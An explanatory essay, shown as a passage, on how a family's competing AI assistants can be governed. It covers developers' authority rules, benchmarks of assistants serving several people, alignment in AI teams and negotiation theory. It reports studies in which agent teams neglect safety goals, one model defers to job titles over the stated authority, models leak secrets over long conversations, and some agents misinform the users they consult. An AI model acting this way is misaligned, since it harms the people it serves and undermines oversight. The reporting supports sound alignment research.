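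Arrow's theorem applies to aims as well as to people. Maya's two assistants can be treated as two voters, one for learning and one for the household. If they share only their rankings of the options, any rule that meets Arrow's other conditions must always follow the same assistant's ranking, as happens when the parents put one aim strictly first. Weighting the two aims avoids this result, but it assumes that the assistants' scores are comparable.

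### What the developers' rules settle

The companies that make the underlying models have already written down priorities of another kind, about whose instructions a model should follow. OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, which sets out how it wants its models to behave. Its core is a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes as a framework for deciding which instructions apply when OpenAI, developers and users want different things. Developers here are companies that build products on the model, such as a tutoring service.

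In September 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the order of authority became Root, System, Developer, User and Guideline. Root rules come from OpenAI, and nothing in a conversation can override them. Guidelines are defaults that instructions from any higher level can override. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values, beginning with faithfulness to human intent. According to Newsroom America's summary, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI still sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to both. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz compares the old and new versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and finds them similar in philosophy and in practice. He complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model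 what to do in hard cases.

*Claude's Constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026) names three main types of principal: Anthropic, operators (companies that build on Claude) and users. Anthropic has the highest authority, and each type gets a different degree of trust. An operator can tell Claude that one user decides about some matters and another user about others. The maker of a household assistant could therefore divide authority by subject among Maya, her parents and the school.

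Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic gives another assistant authority simply because it sends an instruction. Under OpenAI's rules, a message from another company's assistant would usually reach the model as tool output. Since October 2025, OpenAI has said that a model may sometimes treat such output as having implicit authority, if this fits the user's intentions and avoids unintended side effects. Anthropic tells Claude to treat instructions from an agent that is not one of its principals as information. It also wants Claude to treat the agents it works with much like colleagues, in good faith but with some caution. So if the household assistant tells the education assistant to stop at 21:30, the education assistant should take this into account but need not obey unless the parents have put the household assistant in charge.

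OpenAI's rules for agents would also prevent some of the sabotage that happens when assistants misread each other. A model should act only within a scope it has agreed with the user, covering permitted actions, subgoals and costs, and it should prefer reversible steps. An education assistant that followed this rule wouldn't change the router's settings, because Maya's parents never agreed to that.

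Both sets of rules leave a gap when two assistants serve the same people. Suppose the education assistant runs on an OpenAI model and the household assistant runs on Claude. The company behind the education assistant has instructed it to complete every study plan, and the company behind the household assistant has instructed it to protect sleep. Within each product, the company's instruction outranks the family's, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic ranks one company's instruction against the other's. Both assistants could follow their rules and still be deadlocked. The rules also rank only the sources of instructions, so they don't settle how much Maya's revision matters compared with her sleep, which no developer could sensibly decide for every family.

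The parents can fill part of the gap because they use both products. If they give both assistants the same statement of priorities, each should follow it as far as its developer's instructions allow. The family may want to check what those instructions allow. If the tutoring company forbids its assistant to shorten a planned session, the assistant will follow that instruction over the parents' statement, and the parents may find out only when the assistants clash.

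### Can an assistant apply an order of authority?

Written priorities are useful only if assistants can follow them. Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on Muses-Bench, a set of simulated office tasks in which one assistant serves several people. Muses-Bench tests a coordinator rather than two assistants in dispute, but each of Maya's assistants would need the same skills to apply the family's priorities.

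In one task, people of different rank give instructions that may conflict. For example, a chief executive tells the assistant to halt the development of a new model and draft an announcement, while an engineer asks it to continue the work and post updates on a personal blog. The assistant must choose which instructions to accept and then carry them out. The instructions include details that a program can check, such as a limit of 100 words. In the access task, the assistant guards confidential information, such as a salary database, and must answer authorised people while refusing others, some of whom lie about their authority. In the meeting task, it must find a time that suits everyone who has to attend, often by asking people when they are free because they haven't said.

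The table gives scores out of 100 for four of the stronger models. The first column is an F1 score, which falls when the assistant accepts a wrong instruction or rejects a right one.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting secrets | Serving authorised people | Scheduling meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
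| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |

These models are good at working out whose instruction prevails when the order of authority is explicit, but they carry out instructions less accurately when people's requests conflict. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 with compatible requests to 86.8 with conflicting ones, GLM-5.3's fell from 94.2 to 91.2, and the older Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 86 to 62.

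The privacy results should be read alongside the helpfulness results. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never leaked a secret, but it also failed to help many people who had a right to the information. Claude Sonnet 5 was more helpful but leaked more, and its privacy score fell from 99.7 in the first round of conversation to 91.1 in the tenth. If a teenager keeps asking the household assistant what her parents said about her, it may eventually tell her.

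Scheduling was the hardest task. To find out why, Yang and colleagues gave four older models the same calendars and constraints but let a single organiser answer for everyone. Success rose by 15 to 32 points. The models handled the constraints much better than they kept track of separate people. A family therefore has reason to agree on its priorities first and give the assistants one statement, rather than have each member send their own wishes. The absolute success rates are less certain, because a language model played the people in the meetings. With a weaker model in that role, success fell by 3 to 28 points.

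Yang and colleagues also tested whether an explicit policy helps. They added a register of each person's identity, role and authority, with a procedure for resolving conflicts, and measured how well four models carried out conflicting instructions:

| Model | Without the policy | With the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 | 67.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 | 81.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.5 | 45.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 | 68.0 |

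Only the gain for Qwen3-30B and the loss for Claude Sonnet 4.5 are clearly larger than chance would explain. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also lost 6.7 points when job titles contradicted the stated authority, such as when an intern had the final say. It seems to have treated senior people as being in charge despite the instructions. A family that lets Maya decide about Saturdays should check that the assistants don't quietly defer to her father.

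These results show more about how well an assistant applies an order of authority than about the order itself. An answer counts as right if it follows the ranks, which run from 10 for the most senior executives to 1 for an intern. A family has no such scale, and its disputes are often about what the order should be.

Organising the work better helps with some of the difficulties. *ORG-AGENT* (Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a planning method to an existing model. The method splits a request into small steps, records which steps depend on others, and carries them out in that order. At each step it checks the relevant rules, and it keeps notes on what each person has said. When scheduling a meeting, for example, it would ask for any missing availability before proposing a time.

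The method raised the average score on Muses-Bench by 8.3 points with GPT-4o-mini, 4.2 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 5.3 with Qwen3-32B. Scheduling improved most, from 37% to 60% success with GPT-4o-mini, though only from 76% to 79% with the stronger DeepSeek model. However, GPT-4o-mini served authorised people less often (its score fell from 65 to 57), and Qwen3-32B's privacy score fell from 64 to 47. The method helped most in large groups. Each extra person lowered GPT-4o-mini's scheduling success by 4.6 points without the method and 1.7 with it, so a family of four would gain less than a department of ten.

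### Someone has to look after the priorities

Even assistants that understand the priorities may each assume that applying them is another assistant's job. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 tasks in a simulated consultancy and a software team. The teams were better at reaching business goals but worse at following ethical rules. Agents working on a small part of a task overlooked rules that applied to the whole.

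Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, looked for the cause and for remedies. In their main experiment, agents build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents have a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a business goal of spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treatment costs $4,000 and discharge costs $500. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 have sepsis, but the budget covers treatment for only 14. The agents cannot meet both goals, and nobody tells them which comes first.

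In one version, a single agent does the whole job, and in the other, a project manager divides it among eight coders. All the agents in a team run on the same Claude model. Srinivasan and colleagues repeated most versions about 30 times for each of five models. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five, the share of sepsis cases the program caught was 59 percentage points lower when a team wrote it than when a single agent did. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

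The task in a second experiment was to produce a news recommender that would attract many views while keeping out misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models' gaps were 12 to 17 points. A model's good behaviour on its own is therefore a poor guide to how a team of its copies will behave, and a small gap on one task does not mean the gap will be small on another.

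Srinivasan and colleagues then changed how the teams worked. They added a group chat, had agents review each other's work, or told every coder that it was responsible for safety. They also had the manager write a safety document for the whole team, or appoint one coder as safety lead with the power to change any agent's code. The table gives the gain in safety over an ordinary team, in percentage points, estimated across all five models.

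| Arrangement | Sepsis program | News recommender |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document and safety lead | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Single agent, for comparison | 24.1 | 12.4 |

Using the document and the lead together was the most reliable remedy. On the sepsis task, they brought every model's team back to the level of a single agent, and on the recommender they came close for every model except Opus 4.6. Using either one alone gave uneven results. Group chat helped some models and not others, and mutual review was unreliable even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Making every coder responsible did not close the sepsis gap either.

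The agents' records provide a possible explanation. A language model read them to check whether any agent had tested the finished program on real data, noticed that it was missing sepsis cases, and tried to fix it. Agents in ordinary teams did each of these less often than single agents. Differences in these behaviours statistically account for 76% of the safety lead's benefit on the sepsis task but only 6% of the document's. The lead apparently worked by making sure that somebody checked the whole program, while the document apparently made each agent more cautious about its own part. The explanation is weaker for the recommender, where the same behaviours account for little of the gap.

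The models tested were all Claude models, and their teams shared a goal, which makes them an easier case than Maya's assistants. But the same neglect could easily occur in her home. The education assistant could plan sensible sessions and the household assistant sensible dinners without either adding up how much Maya has slept this week. On this evidence, the parents should post their priorities where both assistants can read them and also make one assistant responsible for checking the combined plan.

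Deciding which assistant should have the authority to overrule plans is awkward because each has its own objective. If the household assistant could overrule any plan by citing Maya's welfare, it would soon get its way in every dispute about dinner. The parents could instead let it enforce only the hard limit, so that it could cancel any session that runs past 21:30 but could not choose between B and C.

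## Bargaining: offers, concessions and a fair split

Maya's parents may leave the choice between options B and C to the assistants. The household assistant favours B, which splits the revision between tonight and Saturday. The education assistant favours C, an hour of study tonight after an early dinner. Neither can impose its choice, so they have to bargain.

### What a protocol fixes

A negotiation protocol is the set of rules for bargaining. It sets who may send which messages and when, what counts as an agreement, and when the talks end. The choices left to the negotiators, such as how much to ask for at first and when to give way, are strategy.

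In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) turn a protocol into a message format that software can check. An assistant may make an offer, accept a particular offer, or reject it and leave. Every offer carries a turn number and a deadline, and neither side can change the deadline once talks begin. An assistant that makes its own terms worse twice in a row must give a reason, because it may be confused. A program between the two assistants returns any rule-breaking message to its sender.

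Such rules matter most when different companies built the assistants. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996), in *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, and its application to task oriented domains*, point out that a single designer can program every agent to act for the good of the whole system. Nobody can do this when the agents come from several makers and each agent pursues its own user's goals, but the makers can still agree on rules of interaction. Zlotkin and Rosenschein want these rules to be stable, so that no agent does better for its user by departing from the expected behaviour. A rule that every assistant must open with a generous offer would be unstable, since a company whose assistant ignored it would get its customers better deals.

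Thirty years later, the makers of AI assistants have agreed on how assistants find and message each other but not on how they should bargain. More than 150 organisations have adopted Google's Agent2Agent standard, for example, but Albayaydh and Zhao note that nothing in it makes a negotiation efficient or fair. They designed their message format as an extension to the standard.

### Alternating offers

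In the simplest protocol, the two sides take turns making offers. The side that receives an offer can accept it, leave, or make a counter-offer. The talks end when one side accepts or leaves, or when the deadline passes.

In 1982 the economist Ariel Rubinstein worked out what two perfectly rational negotiators would do under these rules if delay were costly and there were no deadline. Suppose they are dividing something worth 1, and each round of delay multiplies its value by δ, a number slightly below 1. Let *x* be the share that goes to whoever is making the offer. The other side could refuse, make the next offer and get *x* for itself, which is worth δ*x* today. It will therefore accept δ*x* now, and the proposer keeps the rest:

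*x* = 1 − δ*x*, so *x* = 1 / (1 + δ).

If δ is 0.9, the side that goes first gets about 53%. If δ is 0.99, delay barely reduces the value of a deal, so the side that goes first gets just over 50% and its advantage almost disappears. If the two sides differ in patience, the less patient one gets less.

Software can exchange offers in seconds, so the deadline will usually matter more than losses from delay. Suppose Maya's assistants can see each other's scores and the education assistant has the last turn before the deadline. It can propose C, and the household assistant will accept, because C gives it 5 and the fallback only 4. The education assistant can predict this from the start, so it rejects B whenever the household assistant offers it. If the household assistant had the last turn instead, the result would be B.

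### Monotonic concession

The monotonic concession protocol avoids this problem by having both sides move at once.

1. Each assistant makes an offer.
2. If one assistant's offer gives the other at least as much as the other asked for, they have a deal. If this is true of both offers, a coin toss decides between them.
3. Otherwise, each assistant either repeats its offer or makes one that the other side likes better. It may not take back a concession.
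4. If both repeat their offers, the talks end and the fallback applies.

Every further round requires at least one concession, so the talks must eventually end if the list of options is finite. Software can make language models follow this rule. *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us* (2026) did this in a simulated market where the models competed with hand-written negotiating programs.

In Maya's case, the assistants open with C and B. If neither concedes, they get the fallback, which is worse for both. If both concede at once, they just swap positions and toss a coin. The protocol therefore needs a strategy for deciding which assistant should concede. It also requires that each assistant can tell which offers the other scores higher. This would be a demanding requirement for unrelated assistants, but two that serve the same family can share their scores.

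### The Contract Net

Reid Smith introduced the Contract Net in 1980 as a way to distribute tasks among computers. Suppose the household assistant needs somebody to collect Maya's new glasses by Friday. It acts as manager and announces the task. The travel assistant offers to book a courier for £6, and her father's calendar assistant replies that he walks past the shop at 17:30. The household assistant awards the task to the assistant whose reply it prefers, and that assistant reports back when the glasses are home.

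This works well for errands, because everyone wants Maya to have her glasses, but less well for a real disagreement. If the education assistant announced a need for 90 minutes of Maya's time before Monday, it would choose among the replies using only its own objective. The household assistant could leave an evening out of its bids, but it couldn't ask for anything in return.

A home could reasonably use all three protocols. The Contract Net suits errands. Monotonic concession suits disputes between the family's own assistants, because they can show each other their scores. Alternating offers are more practical with outsiders, such as a tutoring agency's booking agent, because each side needs to know only its own scores.

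### Acceptable deals and the Nash solution

A deal is acceptable if it leaves neither side worse off than the fallback. The table shows each assistant's gain or loss compared with the fallback, which the education assistant scores at 2 and the household assistant at 4.

| Option | Education assistant's gain | Household assistant's gain | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −2 | not acceptable |
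| B | 5 | 3 | 15 |
| C | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| D | −1 | 6 | not acceptable |

A deal is Pareto optimal if no other available deal would make one side better off without making the other worse off. This test helps rule out wasteful outcomes such as the fallback, since both assistants do better under B or C. But all four options pass, including A and D, so the test doesn't show whether B or C is better.

The mathematician John Nash proposed a way to choose in 1950. He set four conditions that a fair rule for two parties should meet:

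- **No waste.** The outcome is Pareto optimal.
- **Symmetry.** If the two sides are in identical positions, they gain equally.
- **Independence of scale.** If one side multiplies all its scores by the same positive number, or adds the same amount to each, the outcome stays the same.
- **Independence of unchosen options.** Removing an option that the rule would not have chosen anyway makes no difference, as long as the fallback stays the same.

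Nash proved that only one rule meets all four. It chooses the acceptable outcome with the largest value of

(*u*₁ − *d*₁) × (*u*₂ − *d*₂),

where *u*₁ and *u*₂ are the two sides' scores for the outcome and *d*₁ and *d*₂ are their scores for the fallback. For Maya, B has a product of 15 and C a product of 6, so the rule picks B. Nash's proof also lets the parties agree to toss a coin between options, but no such mixture has a higher product than B here.

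Multiplying the gains favours balanced splits, because a gain near zero makes the product small. It also compares gains by proportion. Moving from C to B cuts the education assistant's gain by a sixth and triples the household assistant's.

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky criticised the fourth condition in 1975, arguing that a side's best possible gain should count even if nobody expects it to get that much. Their rule divides each side's gain by the most it could get from any acceptable deal, and keeps the resulting shares as equal as possible. B gives the education assistant five sixths of its best gain and the household assistant all of its best gain. C gives the education assistant all of its best gain and the household assistant one third. With these numbers, both rules pick B.

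### Zeuthen's rule: who should concede

In 1930 the Danish economist Frederik Zeuthen suggested that the side with more to lose from a breakdown should give way. His measure is a side's loss from accepting the other's offer, divided by its loss if the talks failed.

- Education assistant: (8 − 7) / (8 − 2) = 1/6
- Household assistant: (7 − 5) / (7 − 4) = 2/3

Each fraction is the highest risk of breakdown that side should accept. If the education assistant thought there was a one in six chance that holding out for C would end the talks, it could expect 5/6 × 8 + 1/6 × 2 = 7, the same as it gets from B. At any higher risk, it should take B. The household assistant should hold out for B unless the risk is above two thirds. The education assistant is less willing to risk a breakdown, so it concedes. In the second round it offers B, the household assistant repeats B, and they have a deal.

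Zeuthen's rule and Nash's formula always favour the same offer. The education assistant's fraction is 1 minus 5/6, where 5 and 6 are its gains from B and C. The household assistant's is 1 minus 1/3, where 1 and 3 are its gains from C and B. The education assistant has the smaller fraction because 5/6 is greater than 1/3. Multiplying both sides by 6 × 3 gives 5 × 3 > 6 × 1, which means B has a higher Nash product than C. With more options, the side that concedes gives up just enough that the other side must concede next, and the talks end at the option with the highest product.

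The rule is also stable in this case. If the household assistant follows it, the education assistant gains nothing by refusing to concede, because it would then get the fallback.

Assistants that share their scores don't strictly need to exchange offers, because a few lines of code could multiply the gains and select B. When scores are private, each assistant has to guess the other's scores from its offers, and each has a reason to mislead.

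### Trading across several issues

When the assistants bargain over tonight alone, most changes that help one side leave the other worse off. They can often do better by settling several issues together. Suppose they also have to agree on this month's tutoring budget and on the weekend. The table shows how many points each assistant gets for having its way on each issue, again with invented numbers. Settling an issue halfway gives each side half its points for that issue.

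| Issue | Education assistant wants | Household assistant wants | Worth to education | Worth to household |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight | 60 minutes, early dinner | 30 minutes, normal dinner | 2 | 5 |
| Tutoring budget | £40 | nothing | 5 | 2 |
| Weekend | Revision on both mornings | No revision | 3 | 3 |

If they split every issue down the middle, Maya studies for 45 minutes tonight, the family spends £20, and she revises on Saturday but not Sunday. Each assistant gets 5 points. Suppose instead that the household assistant gets its way tonight, the education assistant gets its £40, and they still split the weekend. Each now gets 6.5 points, because each has given way on the issue worth fewer points to it, and no extra time or money was needed.

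The gain depends on the two sides caring about different things. If both cared most about tonight, they would have much less to trade. The sums also assume that the issues are independent. If the £40 paid for a tutor who comes only on Sundays, a weekend without Sunday revision would make the money useless, and the assistants would have to score whole packages. That is easy for three issues with three settings each, which make 27 packages, but ten such issues make 59,049.

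People often miss such trades because they don't want to reveal what they care about. A buyer who admits that she needs something by Friday invites a higher price. *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes* (Yang and Nyarko, 2026) tests a way round this problem that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa proposed in 1985. Pairs of people first negotiated the sale of a web domain in a role-play. A language model, GPT-4.1, then interviewed each side in confidence. Admitting to a deadline is much safer at this stage because the price is already settled. The model then proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both sides accepted.

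The pairs adopted the revised deal 87% of the time, and rated their satisfaction with the final agreement 0.74 points higher on a seven-point scale than pairs without this help. The model rarely changed the price. It mostly added other terms that people had not thought of or had not dared to raise. Participants were told that they were not competing with each other for their bonus, which probably made them more open than real buyers and sellers, though a family should be more open still.

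Maya's assistants could reconsider their agreement in the same way. If they have agreed on B, moving the family film night from Friday to Saturday could keep Maya from sleeping through her revision and leave the household assistant no worse off. Since B stays in force unless both accept the change, neither risks anything by considering it.

### An early system: calendar agents

Researchers built working assistants that negotiated for their users long before language models. *Conflict Negotiation Among Personal Calendar Agents* (Berry, Albright and colleagues, 2006) describes PTIME, an agent that managed an office worker's calendar. It was part of CALO, a larger personal assistant funded by the US military's research agency.

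When a user wanted to arrange a meeting, PTIME worked out several possible schedules and queried the other participants' agents about how much rearranging each would require. If an agent did not respond, PTIME estimated this from that person's last known calendar and past negotiations. The user chose a schedule, and PTIME sent invitations with a justification. The other people and their agents then either declined or moved their appointments, which could mean negotiating with more agents.

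Berry and colleagues designed PTIME to put its own user first, whereas most distributed scheduling systems of the time looked for the best schedule for the whole office. They still expected other people's convenience to count, because users value cooperation and user studies had found that organisers often take colleagues' constraints into account. This is less even-handed than Nash's rule, since the organiser decides how much a colleague's inconvenience matters.

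Their paper describes a demonstration but doesn't measure how well the negotiations went. A companion paper, *Deploying a Personalized Time Management Agent* (Berry, Conley and colleagues, 2006), lists usability and coordination between agents among the difficulties of deploying PTIME. The order of steps still suits a home. If the education assistant first asked how each study plan would affect the household, it would find out about the spoilt dinner before proposing C.

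### What language models have changed

Older negotiating agents needed a programmer to list the issues, options and scores in advance. A language model can use a parent's remark that dinner should be calm to propose options that nobody listed. In Anthropic's office market, one employee's agent offered a colleague a free day with her dog, and the agents agreed on it in ordinary conversation.

Ordinary language is also prone to ambiguity, which the formal languages of older agents were meant to reduce (Bădică, Bădică and colleagues, 2025, *Contemporary Agent Technology*). "A short session after dinner" could mean 20 minutes to one assistant and 60 to the other. One remedy is to let the assistants talk freely but make only structured offers binding. *From Chats to Markets* (Liu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses this arrangement in 160 simulated purchases, such as renting a flat or ordering food.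 Each turn contains a message and a complete contract, and the agents have a deal when both propose the same contract.

Most negotiations in these tests ended in agreement, and only 0.6% to 8.2% ran out of time, depending on the model. But the average deal captured only 57% to 67% of the value the two sides could have created together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached or nearly reached the maximum most often, in 21% of its deals, though many of these heavily favoured one side. At most 8.9% of any model's deals were both efficient and reasonably even. The models tested, which also included GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, are no longer the strongest available, so newer ones may do better. Maya's assistants also have an easier task, because the simulated buyers and sellers had to hide their preferences.

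Structure seems to help weaker models. Albayaydh and Zhao had pairs of agents divide 100 units of each of two goods. One agent valued the first good twice as much as the second, and the other had the opposite preference. In their basic example, splitting both goods equally gives a total value of 300, while giving each agent all of its favourite gives 400. Two small Llama models, 30 runs each, bargained under three sets of rules:

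| Rules | Smaller model, share of maximum value | Larger model, share of maximum value |
|---|---|---|
| Free conversation, successful talks only | 75% | 76% |
| Fixed message format | 76% | 84% |
| Fixed format with a program checking messages | 78% | 83% |

In free conversation, the models did about as well as if they had split everything in half. The fixed format helped the larger model find better trades. The checking program barely changed the averages but made the results more consistent.

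Models can also make mistakes that an older program would not. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5, when bargaining over a single good, tried to accept loss-making offers even though it had access to its own value or cost. A safeguard blocked the trades. Maya's assistants need a similar safeguard, a single line of code that compares a deal with the fallback before either assistant signs.

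Users also cannot count on shaping a model's strategy by telling it to be tough. In Anthropic's market, buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining did not pay less. Sellers who asked for it got about $6 more per item, but nearly all of this came from the higher asking prices they had set. Zeuthen's result depends on both sides following his rule exactly, so a family that wants the Nash solution should let ordinary code calculate it. The language models can find options and estimate scores.

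### Do the scores mean anything?

This arithmetic depends on made-up scores. A language model may give B a 7 today and a 6 tomorrow, and the score may also leave out something important. The agents in Anthropic's market worked from interviews of under ten minutes, and one bought its owner a snowboard identical to the one he already had.

Unlike adding the scores, Nash's rule doesn't require one assistant's points to be comparable with the other's. If the education assistant's maker doubled its scale, the products for B and C would become 30 and 12, so B would still win, but adding the scores with equal weights would produce a tie. The spacing of each assistant's own scores still matters. If the education assistant gave B a 3 instead of a 7, it would still rank C above B and B above the fallback, but the product for B would drop to 3 and C would win.

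The parents can check how far the scores could be wrong without changing the result. With the other scores unchanged, B wins as long as the education assistant scores it above 4. It also wins as long as the household assistant scores C below 6.5. Rough scores are good enough when the margins are this wide. If a small change would reverse the result, the assistants should ask a person.

Questions about gambles can give meaning to the gaps between scores. The education assistant's 7 for B implies that B is as good as a gamble with a five in six chance of C and a one in six chance of the fallback. The parents could say whether that sounds right for Maya's revision. They should also revisit the scores from time to time. Yang and Nyarko note that earlier software for improving deals often failed partly because it relied on preferences people had stated beforehand, and some users said theirs had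 changed during the talks.

Doing without numbers would not make the choice easier, since the assistants' rankings alone give no reason to choose B over C.

### Does the fallback decide too much?

Nash's rule divides only what the two sides gain beyond the fallback, so a change in the fallback can change the deal. Suppose the parents treat the cut-off as a default and move it to 22:00. The session would still end early if the talks failed, but Maya would get more done and go to bed later. If the education assistant scored this fallback at 6 and the household assistant at 2, the product would be 1 × 5 = 5 for B and 2 × 3 = 6 for C. The family would now have the early dinner (C), even though the parents changed only the router setting.

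More extreme defaults leave nothing to negotiate. If Maya's devices stayed on all evening unless both assistants agreed otherwise, the education assistant would get option A by refusing every offer. If any disagreement cancelled the session, the household assistant would get option D.

The household assistant has no moral claim to a better deal just because its maker gave it control of the router. A defender of the rule can reply that the fallback is what would happen without an agreement, and that no side should have to accept less. This argument is convincing when two strangers trade a bicycle, since either can walk away, but it is much weaker when both assistants serve the same family.

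The parents should therefore choose the fallback as carefully as they choose their priorities, and an assistant shouldn't be able to change its own. A fallback that both assistants find comfortable can prevent agreement. If the parents decided that a coin toss between B and C would settle any deadlock, the education assistant would expect a score of 7.5 from the toss and refuse B, while the household assistant would expect 6 and refuse C, so they would always end up tossing the coin. A fallback that both sides mildly dislike gives them a reason to agree. The parents can also check whether other plausible fallbacks would change the deal. In the original example, B wins unless the education assistant scores the fallback above 6.5.

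### Fair to the assistants, unfair to Maya

Nash's symmetry condition requires equal treatment for the two assistants, but not for Maya. She is the one who has to get up on Saturday morning, and she put B last when the family ranked the options.

The number of parties to the bargain depends partly on which products the family happened to buy. With more than two assistants, the usual extension of Nash's rule multiplies all their gains together, so an aim counts twice if two assistants pursue it. In this example, the family would need seven identical tutoring assistants for C to beat B, but in a closer case the result could depend on whether a company sells one assistant for both sleep and meals or a separate one for each.

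One reply is that the assistants should bargain only over what people's hard limits leave open. If Maya decides about her Saturdays, the assistants can't trade them away without her consent. Another is to include her in the bargaining. Suppose she scores B at 4, C at 5 and the fallback at 2. Multiplying the three parties' gains over the fallback gives 5 × 3 × 2 = 30 for B and 6 × 1 × 3 = 18 for C, so B still wins. But if she would rather be cut off mid-session than lose her Saturday, B is no longer acceptable to her, and only C is left.

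The assistants could also consult their users before and after bargaining. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, tested a protocol in which an agent consults its user at the start, may ask more questions during the talks, and needs the user's consent to the final deal. In 11,200 simulated negotiations, with a language model playing the user, a side earned 13.7% more on average with a user present than without one. It earned no more when the user only told the agent to decide. When the user answered questions at the start and then stayed passive, it earned 7.0% more, so much of the benefit came from the opening conversation.

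Only one side had a user to consult, and its largest gains came at the other side's expense, in games about a single price or a sum of money. In two games about dividing several kinds of goods, where trades could have helped both sides, a user's presence made no significant difference on average. Some agents also misinformed the users they consulted. If Maya's father sits in with the household assistant while she is at school, it may bargain harder against her revision. Her parents would do better to ask her about the Saturday session before the assistants start, and to let her refuse the deal as well.

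## Arguing from reasons

When Maya's assistants bargain, each takes the other's preferences as given. But the education assistant prefers C partly because it expects Maya to miss her Saturday sessions, and no counter-offer will change that belief. If her attendance record showed that she rarely misses one, the education assistant would probably prefer B too, and the assistants would no longer need to bargain.

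### PERSUADER: compromises and arguments

The computer scientist Katia Sycara built PERSUADER, an early program that combined offers with reasons. *Resolving Goal Conflicts via Negotiation* (Sycara, 1988) describes its role as a mediator in labour disputes. The program could propose a contract to a company and a trade union but could not impose one.

*Dispute Mediation* (Sycara, 1990) describes PERSUADER, a program that adapted settlements of similar past disputes, using estimates of how much each side valued each issue. If one side rejected the result, the program either improved the compromise or generated arguments for it.

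To persuade a side, the mediator needed a model of that side's goals. Her earlier paper, *Persuasive Argumentation in Resolution of Collective Bargaining Impasses* (Sycara-Cyranski, 1985), draws a company's goals as a tree, with profit at the top, lower production costs and higher sales below it as ways to raise profit, and wages and materials further down. An argument links the proposal to a goal that matters to the listener. Suppose a union rejects a wage offer as too low. The mediator replies that higher wages would make the company uncompetitive and lead to layoffs. If the union cares more about jobs than pay, it will give way.

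In the paper's main example, a textile company refuses to let length of service decide promotions and layoffs. The mediator argues that such a rule improves morale and so lowers costs. The company answers that several of its key employees are junior and would be laid off first. Because the company has given a reason instead of just refusing, the mediator knows which exception to look for. It recalls a dispute in which the union accepted an exception for key employees in return for extra protection for its own officers. It proposes the same exchange, and the company agrees.

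Sycara-Cyranski ranks six types of argument by how well they persuade. From weakest to strongest, they are appeals to general principle, to special circumstances such as dangerous work, to common practice in the industry, to the listener's past contracts, and to self-interest, and then threats. This ranking suits labour disputes better than households. If the education assistant threatened to book a session at six in the morning whenever the router cut Maya off, the router might give in even though Maya still needed the sleep. Parents could reasonably forbid threats between assistants that serve the same family.

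PERSUADER worked on hypothetical disputes, so it shows how a program can construct arguments but not how often real negotiators would accept them.

### How a reason can improve a deal

Rahwan, Sonenberg and McBurney, in *Bargaining and Argument-based Negotiation*, use an example to show how exchanging only offers can lead a buyer to a worse choice. A car buyer values safety at 18 and cheap spare parts at 12, and each car costs him 10. He believes the Volvo is safe but has expensive parts, and the Toyota has cheap parts but is less safe. To him the Volvo is worth 18 − 10 = 8 and the Toyota 12 − 10 = 2. In fact the Toyota is just as safe, so it is worth 18 + 12 − 10 = 20. He will try to buy the Volvo if the two sides exchange only offers, but he will choose the Toyota if the seller tells him about the cars' safety tests.

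A reason can also reveal a plan that nobody had considered. Rahwan and colleagues cite an example of two home-improvement agents, one hanging a mirror and the other a painting. Neither has all the materials it needs, and they can't agree on a swap because one knows only one way to do its job. Once it learns another way that uses different materials, they can make a deal.

But Rahwan and colleagues also prove that arguing can leave both sides worse off, because an argument may replace a correct belief with a false one. In a later version of the car example, the buyer has settled on a Honda worth 22 to him. The seller, who wants to clear her old Toyotas, mentions a tax cut on locally made cars that raises the Toyota's worth to 23. The tax cut is real in the example, but if she had made it up, she would have talked the buyer out of the better car.

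### Dung's framework: which arguments stand

Assistants that exchange reasons need a way to decide which reasons to accept. In *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, Dung (1995) proposed a method that ignores what the arguments are about. His argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which arguments attack which.

Suppose that Maya's parents treat the 21:30 cut-off as a rule open to exceptions. (If it were a hard limit, no argument could extend the session.) The assistants put forward two arguments:

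- *a*: Maya should study for 90 minutes tonight, because she has an exam on Monday.
- *b*: Maya's devices should go off at 21:30, because she slept badly for the last two nights.

The family can't do both, so *a* and *b* attack each other. Dung's definitions then determine which arguments can stand together:

- A set of arguments is **conflict-free** if no member attacks a member.
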